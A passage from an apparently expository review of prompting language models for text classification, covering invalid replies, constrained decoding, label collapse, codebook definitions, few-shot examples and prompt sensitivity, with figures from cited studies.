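Cook and Song count an unreadable reply as an error, while Ibrahim and Zaki leave invalid replies out, as do Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues. Leaving them out can only raise accuracy, and it raises it most for the models that give the most invalid replies. If Claude Haiku 4.5 were right on 60% of its valid answers, it would score 60% with invalid replies left out and 57% with them counted as errors. For Opus 5, the difference would be about a tenth of a point. Leaving out invalid replies also slightly favours language models over decision models, which return a probability for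 each listed option instead of writing text. Ibrahim and Zaki recorded no invalid answers in 23,703 calls to decision models.

When many replies are invalid, an F1 computed only on the valid ones can be very misleading. In the 5G study, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with extra telecoms training had an F1 of 0.75 when it saw solved examples and always wrote its most probable token. That was the highest F1 of the 26 set-ups tested in this way, but it covered only two of the six threats because the replies for the other four were invalid. Pourhanifeh and colleagues therefore multiplied F1 by the share of valid replies, which lowered the score to 0.25.

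This simple penalty gives a different result from counting each lost reply as a blank. The model had assigned four categories, three of them correct, while the reference answers for all six threats contained 14 categories. With blanks, the earlier formula gives an F1 of 2 × 3 / (4 + 14) = 0.33. Both figures are far below 0.75, and researchers should state which one they use.

The right way to score invalid replies depends on what happens to the texts left without a label. If the pipeline has to label every text, an invalid reply is an error. If a person labels the leftovers, accuracy among valid replies is more useful, as long as the share of valid replies is reported with it. In either case, the failures may not be a random sample. Ministral failed repeatedly on the same eight reviews, which suggests that some texts are more likely than others to cause invalid replies. Dropping those texts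 may change a study's result as well as its sample size.

### How constrained decoding works

At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would take the reply outside the allowed format or label set. Suppose the shop from the earlier example sorts its reviews under the labels "service", "product fault" and "product price".

1. The software splits the labels into tokens and arranges them as a tree. The tree starts with two branches, "service" and "product", and the second divides into "fault" and "price". A token that ends the reply follows each complete label.
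2. The model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual. Suppose it gives "The" 0.50, "service" 0.20 and "product" 0.15.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that does not continue a branch to zero, which removes "The", and rescales the others to add up to 1. "Service" now has 0.57 and "product" 0.43.
4. The software picks the most probable remaining token, here "service", and moves along that branch. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the token that ends the reply.

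Constraining the output to the label list always produces a valid label, but that label may differ from the answer in a free reply. For example, a free reply might have read "The customer reports a product fault". The constraint rules out "The" as the first word and selects the highest-scoring label to start the reply instead, which is "service".

Choosing one token at a time can also miss the most probable label. If the probability of "product" as the first token had been 0.22, split equally between two labels, the software would have chosen it over "service" at 0.20, even though each "product" label had a probability of only 0.11. Scoring every complete label avoids this problem but takes more computation.

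Constraints also differ in what they guarantee. A JSON mode checks only that brackets, quotation marks and commas are placed correctly. A schema also fixes the field names and the type of each value, such as text or a whole number, but it restricts the answer to the label set only if it lists the permitted values.

The edge study used only a JSON mode, which didn't prevent a model from misspelling a field name or inventing a format. Qwen2.5 0.5B had no unusable replies by the researchers' definition, but for 124 records both parts of its answer were wrong and at least one was not on the list. Restricting the model to listed names would have made these answers valid, though not necessarily correct.

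Even under a strict constraint, a model can return an invalid reply. For example, the reply can reach its length limit before the closing bracket. Ibrahim and Zaki still got a handful of invalid answers when they tried structured output with ordinary language models.

### When forcing the format lowers accuracy

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that constraints can do harm. Ray tested two Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2-1.7B, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 artificial problems, first with a prompt that requested JSON and then with a schema that forced it. The share of valid replies rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

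The first accuracy figure includes correct answers inside broken JSON. A program that accepts only valid JSON would have received 12.0% correct answers without the schema, so the schema lowered its accuracy by just one point. The table reports accuracy both ways for each kind of problem.

| Problem | Correct, prompt only | Correct and valid, prompt only | Correct, schema forced |
|---|---|---|---|
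| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Who holds a key after two swaps | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Details for a calendar entry | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All problems | 19.7% | 12.0% | 11.0% |

In arithmetic, nine out of ten correct answers came in replies that broke the format. Without the schema, the models may have written out part of the calculation, which the schema then prevented. A lenient parser would have helped much more here than a constraint. In true-or-false logic, the closest of the five tasks to classification, the schema raised accuracy under a strict parser by six points because many correct answers had come in broken JSON, but accuracy was still worse than random guessing.

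Missing working does not explain every loss. In the key problem, 98.7% of replies were already valid without the schema, yet adding it lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. Ray found a larger drop in a separate test, where Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All of its replies were valid with and without the schema, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was used. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations. For example, a 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes, which the schema allowed because it accepted any positive whole number.

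Part of the effect may come from the software that enforces the schema, since SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy under the schema depended on which of two programs was used. This model was also an exception to the overall pattern. By Ray's figures, the schema raised its accuracy from about 13% to 19%, because it had done poorly with the prompt alone.

Classification studies have found much smaller effects. Cook and Song report that constrained decoding rarely changed accuracy significantly on their five datasets, and Ibrahim and Zaki found a change of less than one point with structured output. Most of the models in those studies were larger than Ray's, but Cook and Song's results for small models suggest that the difference comes from the task rather than model size. Scoring only the allowed label names, rather than letting the model write freely, lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by 2.5 points and changed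 the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B by less than one point. Ray found a 15-point loss for Qwen2.5-3B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.2 3B.

The tasks' different requirements may explain the difference. A sentiment label is short, appears in the prompt and needs no intermediate steps, so a constraint removes little that the model would have used. Arithmetic and swaps need intermediate results, and a calendar entry needs numbers that cannot be listed in advance. A classification task that depends on counting or on applying several rules in turn may be closer to Ray's problems than to sentiment analysis.

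For such tasks, Ray suggests letting the model answer freely and imposing the format afterwards. In a trial with four models and 20 problems of each kind, this gave 40.7% correct answers, all in valid JSON, compared with 26.8% when the schema was imposed from the start. The trial was too small to show that the order always matters. For ordinary labels, restricting replies to the listed names is a reasonable default, and a user can compare it with free replies on about a hundred labelled texts.

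### Single-label collapse

Constraining the output can also hide wrong answers. In Ray's main experiment, the share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% under the schema. A user who monitored only the share of valid replies would have seen a perfect result. In classification, the most extreme form of this is single-label collapse, where a model gives the same allowed label to nearly every text.

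Ibrahim and Zaki limited the base version of Qwen3-0.6B to the letters of the listed options, so every answer was valid. The model scored a macro-F1 of 0.333 on a two-class task about persuasion in conversations and 0.167 on a three-class task about the stance of social media posts. If the classes are equal in size, a model that always gives the same answer would get exactly these scores. The classes do seem to be equal in size, because the published random baselines are 0.500 and 0.333, and unequal classes would make them lower.

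Macro-F1 alone is not enough to show that the model collapsed to a single label on these tasks. On the two-class task, a model that used both labels equally often and was right only a third of the time would also score 0.333. The two cases would differ in accuracy, because a model that always gives the same label is right on half the texts.

The published scores for two other tasks support the same diagnosis. On a three-class empathy task, the model had an accuracy of 33.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.169, almost exactly what it would get by always giving the same answer. On a task about features of Indian English, its accuracy was 44.0% but its macro-F1 was only 0.027. The model could choose among at most 26 letters, so its F1 scores for all labels added up to at most 0.70. If it gave every text the same label and was right 44% of the time, that label alone would contribute 0.61. One label therefore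 probably accounts for nearly all the correct answers.

The answer letters could be the cause, since base models learn late in training to answer with them. A version of the same model with further training on this answer format scored higher on stance (0.482) and persuasion (0.446). But its score on a two-class task about toxic conversations fell from 0.419 to exactly 0.333, so the extra training may have fixed the collapse on some tasks and caused it on another. Trained classifiers can collapse too. RoBERTa-large, an older model that researchers fine-tuned for the persuasion task in 2023, also scored exactly 0.333 on that task.

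A prompt can cause collapse too. In the edge study, Gemma 3 1B never gave an unusable reply, but it got only 3 of 198 records right. It kept answering with the subject "WasteManagement" and the format "WasteContainer", whatever the record contained. The model had most likely copied these names from the prompt, which included one example of a correctly formatted answer, made up of the same two names. Martella and colleagues instead attributed the repeated answer to a strong prior preference in the model.

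The researchers also tried a prompt without the list, in which the example answer held only placeholders. Gemma 3 1B then named the right format for eight of ten records. This suggests that the model could read the records and that the first prompt had prevented it from showing this, although the test was small and was easier because it asked for the format name without the subject. The first prompt did not mislead every small model, since Qwen2.5 1.5B got 95 of the 198 records right with it.

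Collapse is easy to detect by counting how often the model predicts each label, which doesn't require any labelled texts. If one label dominates, the user can replace the example in the prompt or reorder the options, then run the same texts again. If the dominant label changes, the prompt is the cause. If the same label still dominates, the user can try label names instead of letters before concluding that the model is too weak for the task.

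## Using the label definitions or only the label names

A model can give the right label without using the definition in the prompt. A model that didn't use the user's rule about product complaints and relied on the everyday meaning of "negative" would still label most reviews correctly, because most reviews are clearly positive or negative. Its errors would be on the mixed reviews, which the user wrote the rule to handle.

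Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, studied this problem with codebooks that political scientists use to turn texts into data. In the first draft of the paper, Halterman and Keith (2024) described a "universal label assumption", the belief that a label name has one meaning and that the model already learned it in training. In symbols:

P(label | codebook, text) = P(label | text)

If a model uses only the label names, changing the definitions in the codebook never changes its answer. Ignoring the definitions does little harm with film reviews, where nearly everyone means the same thing by "positive", but it causes errors when a label has a local meaning. For example, a model may have learned that support for labour unions is a liberal position, but Australia's Liberal Party is a centre-right party that opposes unions.

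### When a strike is not a protest

Codebooks can define the same label, such as "protest", very differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labour strikes, although many people would call a nurses' picket line a protest. CAMEO, a coding scheme for news about conflict and mediation, includes strikes. But according to Halterman and Keith's revised preprint (2024), CAMEO leaves out rallies in support of a person or policy, which the Consortium counts.

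Suppose a researcher has 1,000 news stories, of which 300 describe protests by the Consortium's definition and another 60 describe strikes. A model that applies the everyday meaning of "protest", which includes strikes, but makes no other errors will label all 360 as protests. Its accuracy is 94%, but its count of protests is 20% too high. If strikes became more common, that count would rise even if protests did not.

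Halterman and Keith warn in *What is a protest anyway?* that a model will apply a category even when the prompt doesn't define it, so a researcher may never notice that the definition is missing. Human annotators would probably have asked early on whether strikes count as protests.

### Seven tests of codebook use

Supplying a definition does not guarantee that the model will apply it. Halterman and Keith designed seven tests to check this and ran them with a codebook for BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. The codebook has 12 categories and about 1,600 words of definitions, clarifications and examples. Some categories are narrower than their names suggest. For example, the codebook does not count an event as a riot if either side is a state force, so when a mob beats police officers during a raid on a gambling den, the right label is "violent political demonstration".

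The first four tests need no human labels. The researchers ran them on four instruction-tuned models: Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. They ran the other three tests on only Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | The codebook and a text | Reply with a listed label | Good, except for OLMo 7B |
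| Definition recovery | A definition copied from the codebook | Name the label it belongs to | Good, except for OLMo 7B |
| In-prompt examples | An example copied from the codebook | Repeat the label the codebook gives it | Good, except for OLMo 7B |
| Reordered codebook | The same categories, reversed or shuffled | Give the same answers as before | All four models changed some answers |
| Exclusion rule | A new exception to one category | Apply the exception only where it fits | Poor for both models |
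| Generic labels | Names such as LABEL_1 in place of the real ones | Choose by the definition | Both models did worse than with real names |
| Swapped labels | Each definition under another category's name | Choose by the definition | Both models did worse than with real names |

To pass the tests for definition recovery and in-prompt examples, a model only has to match a passage to an identical one earlier in the prompt. A pass shows that it can find the right entry among 1,600 words, but not that it can apply the entry to a new text. The results still suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not fail the later tests simply because they lost track of a long prompt.

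The exclusion test comes closest to the problem with strikes. The researchers added a note to one category: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant". They also added a sentence in support of elephants to the text, then tried all four combinations of the original and altered codebook with the original and altered text. The label should change only when both the note and the elephant are present. A model that ignores the codebook can get the other three combinations right, so a pass requires a correct answer to all four. Real codebooks contain many exceptions of this form, although this one is absurd and a model might treat it as a mistake.

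A drop in accuracy on the generic-label test is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the real names, but a name like LABEL_7 also requires symbol binding, as option letters do, which could cause some of the drop.

Model size explains little in these tests. OLMo 7B failed where Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, succeeded, and Halterman and Keith dropped OLMo from the later tests. They also dropped Mistral NeMo 12B because it did not improve enough on the smaller models to justify its cost.

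### How much the codebook helped

Halterman and Keith also measured ordinary accuracy on three codebooks, using weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes and gives common classes more weight. The table compares the original codebooks with versions in a fixed layout of label, definition, clarifications and, for BFRS, examples.

| Codebook | Classes | Commonest label every time | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, new layout | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, new layout |
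|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | 12 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| US protests (Consortium) | 8 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

With the Consortium's original codebook, neither model did better than giving every story the same label. The new layout raised both scores by about 0.13, so the models were using the codebook's text to some extent. The new layout made little difference with 142 categories, where many of Mistral 7B's replies were not valid labels.

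To find out which parts of the codebook mattered, the researchers removed parts of the BFRS prompt and ran Mistral 7B again. The model scored 0.53 with the whole codebook, 0.29 with only the label names, and 0.20 with the names and their basic definitions. Some of the loss may come from the form of the replies rather than from the definitions confusing the model, because both shortened prompts also lacked the closing reminder to answer with only a label name. Removing that reminder alone lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.42.

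In the July 2024 draft, Halterman and Keith reported a very different result for the same model and dataset. Mistral 7B scored 0.51 with only the label names and 0.54 with the whole codebook. The codebook therefore helped the model either negligibly or a lot, depending on details of the experiment, and neither result is a safe guide to other models.

Individual errors give clearer evidence that models can follow a label's name instead of its definition. In one story, Taliban fighters fired on an army post. Mistral 7B chose "attack on state", which the codebook reserves for attacks by another country's armed forces. Its explanation correctly described the attackers as "non-state entities", so the model identified the relevant fact but did not apply the definition. In another story, the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence and the model answered "rally", although the event fitted the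 codebook's definition of a demonstration.

The scores for individual categories fit this pattern. In Halterman and Keith's appendix, Mistral 7B has an F1 of 0.97 for "drone assassination", a name that needs almost no explanation. For "attack on state", it found 95% of the true cases, but only 60% of the stories it gave that label belonged there. The other 40%, about 120 stories, are the kind of error one would expect if the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the name.

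A model can also answer correctly by matching words in the text to a label name. Mistral 7B, for example, correctly labelled a manifesto sentence in favour of "peaceful negotiations" as "peace". Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model matched words or applied the definition. Many common benchmarks have the same weakness. In Banking77, the label names describe the bank enquiries so well that a high score is weak evidence that a model could follow a codebook.

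### Fuller definitions raise the scores of four open models

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used a task where label names are a poor guide to the right answer in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*. The model reads a news sentence and classifies what one marked party did to another, using 15 labels from PLOVER, a successor to CAMEO. The right label depends on whether the action was announced, carried out or ended. If an activist stages a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "protest". If the activist only announces the strike, it is "threaten", and if the activist ends it after negotiations, it is "yield". A model that relies on the everyday meaning of the label names is likely to answer "protest" in all three cases.

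The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with three prompts. The first listed only the label names. The second, a compact codebook, added short definitions and grouped the labels into four broad categories. The third, an enriched codebook, also included examples, notes on the boundaries between similar labels, and rules for difficult cases. The table gives macro-F1 on 1,033 sentences.

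| Model | Names only | Compact codebook | Enriched codebook | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.718 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.610 | 0.106 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.409 | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 | 0.176 |

Every model improved at each step, although Qwen2.5's gain from the enriched codebook was barely distinguishable from chance. Overall, Qwen2.5 gained half as much as the others. It was well ahead of Mistral with label names alone and slightly behind it with the enriched codebook. A user who compares models with a short prompt may therefore pick the wrong one for a long codebook. The four models are too close in size for the table to show any effect of parameter count.

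The enriched codebook helped most with fine distinctions. When He and colleagues scored only whether the model had recognised cooperation or conflict, the average score was 0.893 with label names alone and 0.914 with the codebook. When they scored the four broad groups, the average rose from 0.597 to 0.808.

Even with the enriched codebook, the four models scored far below an earlier system built for this scheme, which reached 0.824 on the same 15 labels. The sentences therefore evidently contain enough information for a much better score. The earlier system tests whether a sentence supports each of a set of hand-written statements. It then applies the rules about timing in order through a fixed decision tree, so it doesn't depend on a model to follow them.

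### Changing the order or the names

He and colleagues then repeated several of Halterman and Keith's tests on 312 of the sentences. They report these results as averages over the four models, which hides any differences between the models.

Reversing the order of the entries in the enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the answers, or about 66 of 312. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the newly correct answers roughly offset the newly wrong ones. A researcher who checked only accuracy would therefore not notice that the order of the entries affects which labels enter the dataset. With the compact codebook, the reversal changed 25.5% of answers.

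When the labels had generic names like LABEL_1, the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the compact codebook and 0.519 with the enriched one. Random guessing among 15 labels would score about 0.07, and the models scored 0.152 when the prompt had one solved example per label but no definitions. The models must have used the definitions, since the generic names reveal nothing. This is the best evidence that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters do more than match names.

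With swapped label names, the scores fell to 0.105 and 0.081. In one case, the altered codebook listed the definition of a threat under the name "aid", and the text reported that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The correct answer was therefore "aid", but the model still answered "threaten".

Together with the generic-label result, this suggests that the models use the definition when the name is uninformative and rely on the name when the two conflict. However, the swapped prompts were inconsistent, because He and colleagues changed the heading of each entry but left the original names in the general instructions, some definitions and the sample answers. The enriched instructions, for instance, still stated that a protest to request something counts as "PROTEST". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of familiar names from that of contradictory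 instructions.

The swapped test is also harder than anything a user is likely to need. Real codebooks narrow or widen a word's meaning but rarely replace it with the meaning of another word. Human annotators might also make mistakes if they had to write "aid" for every threat, but neither study tested people on the altered codebooks. A low score on swapped names suggests that a model may make errors when a codebook strays far from ordinary usage, but it doesn't show that the model would mishandle a single exception such as the one for strikes.

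### Earlier experiments with flipped and meaningless labels

Before researchers tested codebooks, they studied how label names affect models by using solved examples instead of definitions. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that assigning random labels to the examples in a prompt barely lowered accuracy. The models seemed to get the topic, the format and the list of labels from the examples, and to rely on their earlier training for the rest.

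Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether this changes with model size. In one experiment they flipped the labels, so that every example of praise was marked "negative" and every complaint "positive", but scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50%.

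- OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped examples.
- The original GPT-3 models, with roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance.
- Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%.
- Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance at any size.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples could show what each label meant. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only with 540 billion. Easier tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, did not need such a large model.

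Only the PaLM models in Wei and colleagues' study differed in size alone, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. The researchers counted the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion parameters, as small because it behaved like the small ones. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and several of its other models.

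The effect of instruction tuning may matter more now, because nearly everyone who classifies texts by prompt uses an instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning improved learning from meaningless labels, where Flan-PaLM 8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM 8B. But it also made models more likely to follow the usual meaning of real labels. The low scores on swapped codebooks in 2026 fit this result, although those prompts relied on definitions rather than examples.

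### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that these experiments mix. Task recognition means working out from the prompt which familiar task the user wants. A model that sees reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can recognise sentiment analysis even if the labels are assigned at random. Task learning means learning a new link between texts and labels, as when the labels are "foo" and "bar".

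The researchers tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. This could explain why a small model can match a large one on sentiment and still fall behind on a specialist's categories. Recognition is enough when the label names describe the categories well, but applying a codebook that redefines them requires something closer to learning.

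Later work supports the distinction but shows that a small model's weakness does not depend on its parameter count alone. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) repeated the flipped-label test on LLaMA and Falcon models, with as many examples as the prompt could hold. Most models still did significantly worse than with normal labels, so even many examples did not fully override the labels' usual meanings. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse results from examples. When they combined two small models according to these two abilities, the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters.

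### Is a larger model better at following definitions?

The evidence doesn't directly show how model size affects the use of label definitions. The experiments of 2023 compared a wide range of sizes, but they taught the labels through examples, and their models are now old. The codebook tests used definitions, but their open models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters. A model with 1 or 4 billion parameters could plausibly rely more on label names than one with 30 billion. Running the generic-label and exclusion tests on several sizes of one current model family would test this directly.

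In one comparison beyond this range, Halterman and Keith gave OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o the full BFRS codebook in July 2024, and it scored 0.74 against Mistral 7B's 0.54. They did not test GPT-4o with label names alone, so its lead could come from following the definitions more closely, understanding the stories better, or both.

Training on labelled examples can close such a gap, but it may teach a model the categories of one codebook without teaching it to follow codebooks in general. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on the Consortium's codebook and tested it on BFRS, it scored between 0.44 and 0.48, below the 0.54 it scored without this training. They suspect that teaching the general skill would require dozens of codebooks. Content moderators face the same problem, because each platform defines harassment and spam in its own written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard,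 a pair of open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, for this purpose. They classify a text by whatever policy the user puts in the prompt.

### Checking a model with your own codebook

A user can run the most informative of these tests in an afternoon. Reversing the order of the codebook needs no labelled texts, and the answers that change are probably the borderline cases a person should check first. Classifying a labelled sample with the label names alone, and again with the full codebook, shows whether the definitions help. The sample should include many texts where the codebook and everyday usage disagree, such as strikes under the Consortium's definition of "protest", because a random sample may contain too few to affect the score.

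If the model keeps getting those texts wrong, the easiest change to try is renaming the label. For example, "Protest, not including strikes" puts the exception in the name, where the model is most likely to use it. Neither Halterman and Keith nor He and colleagues tested this, but their results suggest that a name and a definition work best when they imply the same answer.

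## What solved examples, longer instructions and reasoning add

Besides defining the labels, a user can add solved examples, describe the task in more detail, or ask the model to reason before it answers. Suppose the prompt for the battery review includes one solved example, "The screen cracked within a week", with the label "negative". The example shows that the reply should be a single word and that a product fault counts as negative. A large model can usually infer the form of the reply from the instruction, so the example mainly helps it with the boundary between categories. A small model may need help with both, and may also pick up patterns the user did not intend, such as how often each label appears among the examples.

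### Zero to eight examples on news articles

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a dataset whose four categories are world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table gives macro-F1 by the number of solved examples in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters at a time. The makers of the last two models have not published the models' sizes.

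| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

One example raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34. A single article cannot teach a model four news categories, so the model must already have been able to tell them apart. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the example taught it the form of the answer. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of this model's replies were invalid. With eight examples, the score fell almost to its original level. They attribute the drop to the length of the prompt, but eight short news items come to only several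 hundred tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain it.

The two larger Llama models did best with no examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples made the 70-billion-parameter model deliberate instead of just naming a category, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the model chose the labels it had seen more often, since one or two examples cannot cover four categories. That would fit the model doing worst with two examples and partly recovering with five, but it would not explain why Llama 3.1 8B did best with two. The researchers used one fixed selection of examples, so some of the variation may come from the particular articles they chose.

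GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite never gave an invalid reply. Solved examples raised their scores by at most 0.05 and 0.04, respectively. With 200 articles, gains that small could be due to chance.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the measured effect of examples depended heavily on the parser. Dwivedi and Soni first used one that rejected many replies, then replaced it.

| Examples | Invalid, first parser | Macro-F1, first parser | Invalid, second parser | Macro-F1, second parser |
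|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0% | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0% | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0% | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 2% | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 2% | 0.781 |

The model seems to fail when given five examples if its replies are read with the first parser, but its score drops by 0.12 with the second. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the difference to wordy replies, but this explanation does not fit the published details. The reply they quote, which ends in "World", is longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. The first parser, as printed, would also have accepted it, because it searches for a label name anywhere in the reply. The second parser, as printed, could recover only variant spellings of "Science/Technology", a category that covers a quarter of the articles. The cause of the failures is therefore unknown, and the 70B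 results are weaker evidence than their confidence intervals suggest.

### Why examples helped with survey answers and hurt with court opinions

Two studies of more specialised categories reached opposite conclusions about examples. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), three models sorted 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey panel into 22 categories, including "interest", "incentive" and "dutifulness". One prompt listed only the category names, another added descriptions, and a third gave the names with one solved example per category.

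| Model | Accuracy, names only | Accuracy, descriptions | Accuracy, 22 examples | Unusable replies, names only | Unusable replies, 22 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 58% | 74% | 821 | 161 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 60% | 74% | 77% | 800 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 80% | 220 | 287 |

The examples raised macro-F1 by 0.18 for both open models and left GPT-4o at about 0.7. Part of the gain came from more replies being usable. With names only, 84% of Llama's replies were usable and 66% of those were right, which gives an accuracy of 0.84 × 0.66 = 0.55. With examples, 97% were usable and 76% of those were right, which gives 0.74. If only the share of usable replies had changed, accuracy would have reached 0.97 × 0.66 = 0.64, so slightly less than half of Llama's gain in accuracy came from more usable replies, and the rest came from more of those replies being right. By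 the same calculation, usable replies account for about 60% of Mistral NeMo's gain.

Examples helped Llama distinguish answers about interest from answers about curiosity. Given only the category names, it put 287 answers about interest under "curiosity", compared with 16 when it was given examples. GPT-4o rarely confused the two even without examples. Examples made it less accurate on "no reason", the category that human coders used for entries such as "xxx". It recognised 134 of 359 such answers without examples and 50 with them.

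Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, had models classify 647 sentences from Texas criminal cases as stating a fact, an issue, a rule, an analysis, a conclusion or something else. Llama 3 8B scored 65.4% without examples and 50.5% with five. SaulLM-54B, a larger model with extra training on legal texts, scored 67.4% without examples and between 54.4% and 67.7% with one to five, with no clear trend as the number increased.

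The researchers advise against few-shot prompts for this kind of task, but their second experiment weakens that advice. With a different prompt template, five examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by only 2.2 points, from 67.2% to 65.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The model still scored 65.5% with 40 examples. Its accuracy fell clearly only with 60 or more, and reached 53.9% with 100.

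The source of the examples is a likely reason why the two studies disagree. Model family and size do not explain it, since a small Llama model did better with examples in one study and worse in the other. The survey examples were real answers from the same dataset, and the researchers left them in the test data. Many survey answers are a few words long and probably recur, so the prompt may sometimes have included the right label for the exact answer being classified. The legal examples came from a separate set of 100 generic sentences, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these matched the language of Texas courts poorly.

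The mix of labels in the examples may also have mattered. The legal examples represented five categories equally, but 62% of the test sentences were facts. If a model's answers follow the mix in the prompt, it will answer "fact" too rarely and lose accuracy. With five examples under the first template, Llama did worse than a classifier that always answers "fact". But the survey examples were just as balanced, even though two categories accounted for 60% of the answers, so an even mix does not always reduce accuracy.

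Unreadable replies may have contributed to the drops in accuracy on the legal task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored exactly 5.41% with every type of prompt, and the same share of the test sentences belonged to the catch-all category. The scoring software therefore probably put every unreadable reply in that category. If the first template with examples also led Llama to write replies that the software couldn't read, part of Llama's apparent drop would have nothing to do with legal reasoning.

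Adding many examples can also lower accuracy outside law. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reports this decline for some models classifying software requirements, even when the examples came from the same field. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), which tested classification of table rows, Mistral 7B improved with up to 16 examples and then slowly got worse as more were added.

### When a fuller instruction lowers the score

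Before comparing short and full instructions, one needs a way to tell a better prompt from a lucky one. Prompt sensitivity is the spread of a model's scores over prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. If *A*ᵢ is the accuracy with prompt *i* and *Ā* is the average over *n* prompts, the usual measure is the standard deviation:

sensitivity = √[ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ − *Ā*)² / *n* ]

A model that scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 with three paraphrases of a prompt has a sensitivity of about 0.08. Reporting only the first score would overstate the model's typical accuracy by 0.10.

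*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten full ones on each of seven datasets. A minimal prompt for film reviews is the review followed by "All in all, the film was". A full prompt names the task and lists the allowed labels. The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

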